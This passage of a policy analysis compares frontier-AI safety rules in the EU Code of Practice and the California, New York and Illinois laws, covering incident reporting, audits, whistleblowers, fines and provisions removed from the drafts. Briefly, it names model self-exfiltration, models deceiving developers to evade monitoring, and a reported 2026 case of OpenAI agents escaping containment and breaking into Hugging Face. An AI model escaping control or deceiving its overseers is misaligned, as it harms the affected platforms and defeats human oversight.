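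After releasing a model, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to it, normally including a version with minimal safeguards, and usually cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The developer must also review its framework at least once a year. If the model is among its most capable, the developer must update the model report every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it.

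### Incident deadlines

The Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with a deadline in days. The deadline runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model contributed, directly or indirectly, to the incident.

| Harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
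| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, so the deadlines seem to reflect how fast the damage could spread more than how grave it is. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They also track near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger the reporting deadlines.

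Latham & Watkins complained in 2025 that the Code left unclear which incidents companies must report. The Commission has since issued a standard form, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A form makes reports easier to compare, but a company must still decide whether its model "led to" a harm that a human hacker also helped cause.

### Who signed and who refused

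The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. An earlier Commission list had 28. Eight of those are no longer listed and one has been added, but the eight are little-known organizations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, so their departure hardly affects frontier safety. No major Chinese developer is on either list, which weighs against the argument that China has taken over the safety role from the West. However, the Act also binds Chinese companies that place such models on the EU market.

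Some companies signed the Code of Practice reluctantly. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI's choice is useful evidence of what companies object to, because it accepted the most demanding chapter and rejected the two shorter ones.

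Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. He expected it to slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

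Kaplan's second point has some basis, because Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, risk tiers or a two-day deadline. His complaint about uncertainty is harder to accept, because a company that does not sign the code must still meet the four duties and persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate.

That choice mattered less while Meta trailed its rivals. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would publish the weights. By October, Meta was describing a newer model, Muse Wonder, as a match for ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). If Muse Wonder poses systemic risk, the four duties apply whether or not Meta publishes its weights. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta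 η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reports that on November 30 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent. That message may not have been a formal notification under Article 52, but it shows that Meta expects to deal with the regulator despite having refused the Code.

### What a company owes if it has not signed

| Subject | Every developer of a model with systemic risk (AI Act) | Signatories of the safety chapter (Code) |
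| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line | Framework approved within four weeks after that |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art methods, with adversarial testing | Outside evaluators as well, with two exceptions |
| Risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Measurable tiers; proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Incidents | Report without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days |
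| Security | An adequate level | Named attackers and a list of protective measures |
| Documents | Technical documentation when the AI Office asks for it | Framework and model report sent without being asked |

The right-hand column may also matter to companies that haven't signed the Code. Latham & Watkins expects that the AI Office may, for practical reasons, look for measures comparable to the Code's, but notes that holding a non-signatory to the Code itself would contradict its voluntary status. Meta, which hasn't signed, could therefore propose a different testing regime, and the AI Office would have to judge it on its merits. A signatory has less room to argue because it has already agreed to a method.

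### How the rules could weaken without a new law

The legal text is good evidence that the duties are in force for new models. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, but the official text still has the 10^25 threshold and the notification procedure.

However, the rules can come to require less without anyone reopening the AI Act, because the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Raising the threshold wouldn't necessarily weaken the rules, since the Code's drafters suggested updating it to keep them focused on the most advanced models. It would weaken them if any frontier developer were no longer covered.

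The Code's standards also change with industry practice. It defines "best practice" as whatever developers of these models accept as the best available method, and the "state of the art" as research and technology beyond that. If every company cut its testing budget, best practice could decline even if the Code's text stayed the same. The state of the art would probably hold up better, because academics and government institutes contribute to it too. The Code is also designed to be temporary, and the harmonised standard that will eventually take over its role could be stricter or looser.

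So far the Commission has kept working on the Code's details. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of who inside a company should oversee, manage, monitor and audit systemic risk. The Code presumes, for example, that a large company will assign the monitoring of risk to an executive who does not also run research or products. The analysis comes with a checklist for companies, and publishing one 15 months after the Code appeared suggests that officials do not mean to let the Code lapse.

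The Code makes it hard for outsiders to discover whether developers follow the rules. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Checking whether companies keep their promises therefore falls mainly to officials. In 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter thought the AI Office had too few officials and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

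## What the laws of California, New York and Illinois require

The state laws are mandatory, unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can decline to sign. California passed the first one, and legislators in New York and Illinois copied most of its wording, so the later two laws matter mainly where they differ from California's.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a more demanding bill. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office called the state a leader in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase also used in Biden's revoked order. The announcement promised both innovation and safety, which is plausible because the law requires little of companies. A staff analysis for a California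 State Assembly committee described the bill as "very light-touch".

### Which developers and which risks

S.B. 53, whose enacted text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must count the compute they use for later training as well as for the original run. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If its developer used another 7 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good answers), the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and the law would apply.

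Most of the demanding duties fall only on large frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little is therefore exempt from those duties. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future. It required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

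The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to the harm by doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
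- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight narrows the definition considerably. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

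### The framework and the report on each model

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards the developer will then apply;
- how the developer reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
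- its use of outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers.

The developer must describe its approach to each subject but can choose that approach itself. The law does not set a threshold that a model must stay below or a test that it must pass. The framework must address the use of outside assessors, but the text does not clearly require a developer to hire any.

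The duty to follow the framework is the bigger change from voluntary practice. Before 2026 a company could ignore its own safety plan and risk only embarrassment, but now it can be fined. However, precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the duty also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. A developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under that wording, a company could loosen a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it, and explain the change a few weeks later.

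Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California’s SB 53*, describes the summaries as a duty for all frontier developers, but the enacted text requires them only from large ones. The report can be part of the system card that many companies already publish with a new model, so a careful developer may have had little to change.

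Under the law, a model counts as released once any outside party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to selected customers therefore seems to require the report straight away. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners in June 2026 looks like such a case, if those partners were using the model rather than testing it for OpenAI.

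Models can also cause harm before anyone outside the company can use them. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing.

The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

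### Critical safety incidents

California requires developers to report four kinds of event, which it calls critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
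4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents.

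California's law is meant to give officials early evidence of danger, but only its deception clause covers a warning sign that has not yet hurt anyone. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft clause would not require the developer to report it until someone was injured. In 2026, in one of the clearest warnings so far, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

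The law exempts individual incident reports from disclosure, so the public will not see them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. If only two or three companies report anything, readers may learn little from the aggregated information.

The office may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would violate California law. No federal duty to report such incidents exists yet, so this option is unavailable.

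### Whistleblowers and penalties

S.B. 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing.

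The rules of proof favour the employee. For example, once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order the company to pay a winning employee's legal fees.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments to S.B. 53 narrowed who is eligible for its special whistleblower protection. The amendments did narrow eligibility, but "illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower statute still protects employees who report a violation of S.B. 53. For example, an engineer who works on an ordinary product feature and discovers that a colleague has faked a safety test is probably outside the special protection, but the general statute protects the engineer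 for reporting a violation. Employees outside the safety team have less protection when they report a serious danger that breaks no law.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The enacted law has no higher tier for repeated violations, although *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre, mentions fines of up to $10 million for them. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a single fine is unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn much more from an early release. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity and the evidence that comes out in a lawsuit.

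Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer that released a model without a transparency report would break the law but face no fine under it.

### What New York added

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The rewritten version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) is almost identical to California's law in its definitions, the contents of the framework and the transparency report. Unlike California's law, it has no section on whistleblowers.

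New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York uses California's definition of an incident, so developers must report the same narrow set of events in both states.

The larger difference is that New York is setting up an office to administer the law within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The developers share the cost of running the office, so it does not depend entirely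 on the state budget.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. Unlike a licensing system, the act sets no safety standard that a company must meet before it files. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs, a trivial amount for companies of this size. Fines for breaking the main duties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

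The new office can also make rules. It may consider, for instance, requiring more information after an incident or having developers send it their safety frameworks directly. New York's law could become stricter without another vote in the legislature, although a future administration could leave the power unused. A developer that wants to send internal risk summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state.

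### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the law's requirement that developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires this.

The enacted text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must go through an audit in roughly these steps:

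1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor with relevant competence, including experience of employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.
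3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report also sets out the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

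Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a particular biological weapons test before every release and to withhold any model that scores above a stated level. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test, who saw the result and whether the developer kept its promise. The developer could still receive a clean report if it had set the level far too high, because the audit covers compliance with the developer's own standard. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) makes the same point about companies' own standards. The law firm Akerman compares the arrangement to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it.

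Even so, the audit adds a useful check. A company that breaks its own framework violates the Illinois law, and the auditor's report would help the attorney general decide where to investigate. The auditor also sees the unredacted documents, which California's officials have no express right to see. Illinois officials may not see everything either, since the developer can redact the copy it gives them. But another clause exempts unredacted reports held by state officials from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected officials to obtain some of them.

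MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. That time is useful because the law requires both auditing skill and knowledge of frontier safety, and few organizations are likely to have both. The duty to publish and follow a framework also begins in 2028, a year after the law's remaining duties.

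| Duty of a large frontier developer | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report for each new model | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement with the state | No duty | January 2027 | January 2027 |
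| Hire an independent auditor | No duty | No duty | January 2028 |

In early December 2026, only California's law binds developers. The delay in Illinois matters less because developers will already have published frameworks for California. Until 2028, however, the Illinois attorney general cannot enforce the state's own framework duty against a company that breaks its promises.

Illinois's law otherwise combines features of the other two. It has New York's 72-hour deadline and scale of fines, a disclosure statement that companies must renew every year, and whistleblower protection modelled on California's. The state also amended its general whistleblower statute to protect any employee who reports a violation of the new law in good faith. Developers may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois law only if that standard includes equivalent audits.

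Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The frontier laws are a mild example, because a developer can use one framework in all three states and send every incident report within 72 hours. The extra work is mostly two registrations and one audit.

### "Trust but verify"

The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Newsom's request after his veto. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out S.B. 53, explains the reasoning. Detailed rules written too early may entrench the wrong measures, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies are supposed to verify the companies'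 claims, and legislators can use the evidence to decide what to require next.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His support is politically useful to the three state laws because Democratic governors signed all of them.

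S.B. 53's provisions for trusting developers are much better developed than its provisions for verifying their claims. The law does not authorize officials to inspect a developer's tests or have an outsider repeat them. The Office of Emergency Services reviews what companies choose or are required to send, and the attorney general can sue. Beyond that, the state depends on whistleblowers, on journalists and researchers who compare a company's promises with its conduct, and on the ban on false statements. Singer and colleagues overstate what the law as written provides when they claim that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims."

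The expert group had warned that transparency was not enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the experts' comparison with tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though evidence of harm was available. The experts concluded that independent verification was necessary. ARI argues that without it, S.B. 53 may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. This worry is reasonable because a company's published summary can look complete even if the tests were poor.

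The Illinois law requires audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as part of a broader shift towards independent verification. Auditors can establish whether a company kept its promises, but the law does not require them to judge whether those promises were adequate. Someone with access to the model would have to test it to find that out.

Singer and colleagues also recommend that California do more, by strengthening its system for evaluating models, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These jobs give their practical advice some weight, but are also a reason not to treat the report as an impartial assessment of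 the law.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two new California laws on verification. S.B. 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state approves independent verification organizations. If someone sues a developer over harm from AI, a court can consider an audit by one of these organizations, but the audit does not settle the case. A.B. 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

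In September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to make recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on November 16, and the state had not released them when Moses wrote. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

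### Similar bills in other states

Michigan considered audits before Illinois did. In 2025 Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill that combined transparency duties, whistleblower protection and third-party audits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS includes that bill, H.B. 4668, and a Massachusetts Senate bill in its comparison of frontier AI rules. Neither state had enacted a frontier law by late October 2026, when Bailey's list contained only California, New York and Illinois.

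A CSIS analysis covering the period to June 2026 found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Illinois is a slight exception, because its yearly outside compliance audits go further than what California or New York requires. But Illinois only added these audits to California's model, in which each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

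## What was cut from the drafts before they became law

California's law, which New York and Illinois then copied, is a much weaker version of an earlier proposal. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have barred developers from releasing dangerous models, but both governors rejected those versions. The drafts therefore help show whether the rules became law because politicians had weakened them.

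### S.B. 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024. It was the first US bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*. The version that passed that August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, and some expensive modified versions of them. A developer would have had to:

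1. secure the model before training began, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy under the developer's control;
2. test before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent it;
3. keep the model off the market if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained;
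4. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

The bill also covered companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and the purpose of the work, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's machines.

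The attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeated violation. The maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model covered, and ten times as much for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

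Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Phillips-Robins and Singer describe worries that the shutdown duty would hurt open-source development and that cloud companies would have to spy on their customers. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so the first worry was partly misplaced. But the bar on release also covered copies other people had modified, and a company that publishes its weights can do little about those.

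Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the tech industry's power.

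The focus on large models may not have been the deciding reason for Newsom's veto. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which has the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. He may have thought the focus on large models mattered less in a law about disclosure. His veto message did not mention the liability or shutdown provisions, which were among the most controversial.

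### The expert report and the audit duty

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models. Its June 2025 report endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess the models. The group thought compute thresholds worked best, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve closer scrutiny.

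Supporters of outside assessment argued that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology, so disclosure can reveal only what developers already know. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and have no commercial ties to it. Commenters on a draft pointed out that outside assessment would be difficult in practice because the field had few evaluators, no agreed standards and poor access to the models.

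Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt S.B. 53 around the report in July 2025. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out that the bill did not make developers liable for harm their models cause.

A week later the bill became stronger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, lists changes that Wiener had accepted, including a yearly independent audit from 2030. The late start was meant to give the auditing business time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to check compliance against. The second check would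 have countered developers' incentive to make vague promises, which remains under the signed law. The same committee had proposed audits for S.B. 1047 the year before, according to its *SB 1047* analysis.

The audit, the shutdown disclosure and the tiered fines were later dropped. The Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill on August 29 with an amendment that weakened it, and dozens more edits followed on September 5, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly passed the amended bill a week later by 57 votes to 7. Other July additions stayed in, including the duty to state capability thresholds, the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers and the yearly anonymized summary of incidents.

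| Provision | S.B. 1047, as passed in August 2024 | S.B. 53, with the July 2025 changes | S.B. 53, as signed in September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No bar | No bar |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be capable of it | Developer must disclose whether it is capable of it | No duty |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | No duty |
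| Theft of model weights | Report it if it increases the risk of critical harm | Always report it | Report it only if death or injury results |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Much the same, plus board members | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |

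Some changes made the bill stricter. Wiener lowered the number of deaths or injuries that count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the higher amount had applied only to companies that knowingly and repeatedly endangered life. For an unintended, harmless violation, such as a late report, the July text capped the fine at $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to fix the problem. The signed law allows a fine of up to $1 million for such a violation.

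### Who asked for the cuts in California

Wiener's spokesman said the September edits came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help and later endorsed the bill. Wiener also met with TechNet, a trade group. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested which edit, Wiener's office said it could not answer. The Senate Rules Committee later withheld its records of direct communications with Wiener.

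The letters that companies sent to the legislature are the next best evidence. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked legislators to let developers rely on their existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of their evaluations. They accepted that the whistleblower section could protect contractors but objected to classing them as employees. They also objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. The signed law gave them most of what they asked for and went further by leaving contractors out of the special protection. Legislators did not adopt their argument that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

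A match between a letter and a later amendment does not prove that the letter caused the amendment. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, did tell the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team on the whistleblower provisions, citing trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought some of their concern was fair. Nobody has given a comparable account of who removed the audit duty.

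In 2024, industry opponents warned that liability would crush small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they now objected, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, to paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. These objections were milder, which suggests that dropping liability had already removed much of industry's reason to oppose the bill.

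### New York's rewritten bill

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. It barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers had to publish a safety plan before release and report any theft of model weights that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. State officials could read most of what a company redacted. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as under S.B. 1047 for a model that cost $100 million to train.

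Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. City & State New York (2025) reported that in December she offered legislators a text copied almost word for word from S.B. 53. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that her draft removed both the release ban and a duty to adopt detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce the risk of harm. AI companies and startups had asked for this model, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against the bill.

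The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, won some concessions. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the 72-hour reporting deadline and the higher fine for repeated violations among the ways the final law goes beyond California's. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million fine, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The maximum fines still fell by 90%, and the release ban did not return. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* adds that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

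New York legislators removed the yearly audit requirement from the RAISE Act themselves, although Hochul often gets the blame. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces the removal to an amendment that preceded hers. When Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the state bills in July 2025, the version New York's legislature had passed contained neither an audit duty nor whistleblower protection. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead counts the audit among the duties that Hochul's amendments dropped. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the audits.

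The release ban was the most important loss. Under both states' versions, the developer would have judged the risk itself and answered to the attorney general afterwards, so neither was a licensing scheme. CSIS uses Anthropic's Mythos model to show what such a rule could add. Anthropic chose to restrict the model in April 2026, but no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have chosen differently for commercial reasons. The companies reasonably objected that a developer would have had to guess what a court might later consider an unreasonable risk.

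### Outside evaluators in Europe

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice also fought over who should check the developers' work. Companies argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, which lets a developer evaluate its own model. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS reports that the outside evaluation requirement survived in a somewhat reduced form, with two exceptions.

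The four compulsory risks in the final Code are fairly close to those in the American laws, because the Code lets each developer decide whether harms to fundamental rights count as systemic.

European legislators never seriously considered a shutdown duty or obligations for computing providers, and experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found S.B. 1047 too burdensome at the time. California cut far more than the EU did partly because its legislators began by asking for more, so the amount cut from a draft is a poor measure of the final law's strength.

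### Whether the cuts were the price of survival

Critics think the legislators gave up the most important provisions. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft of S.B. 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that the law is "nowhere near good enough" if it is the only AI safety law California ever signs. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California legislators, had warned Congress in 2024 that lobbyists would arrive at the last minute to change each "shall" to "may".

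CSIS describes the same events more favourably. In its account, state bills lose their most controversial provisions and legislators learn from one another's bills, so a modest law gives later legislators something to build on. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress in June 2026 included the core measures of the state laws, although it would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor of S.B. 53, defends disclosure as "evidence-generating policy" that can guide stricter rules later.

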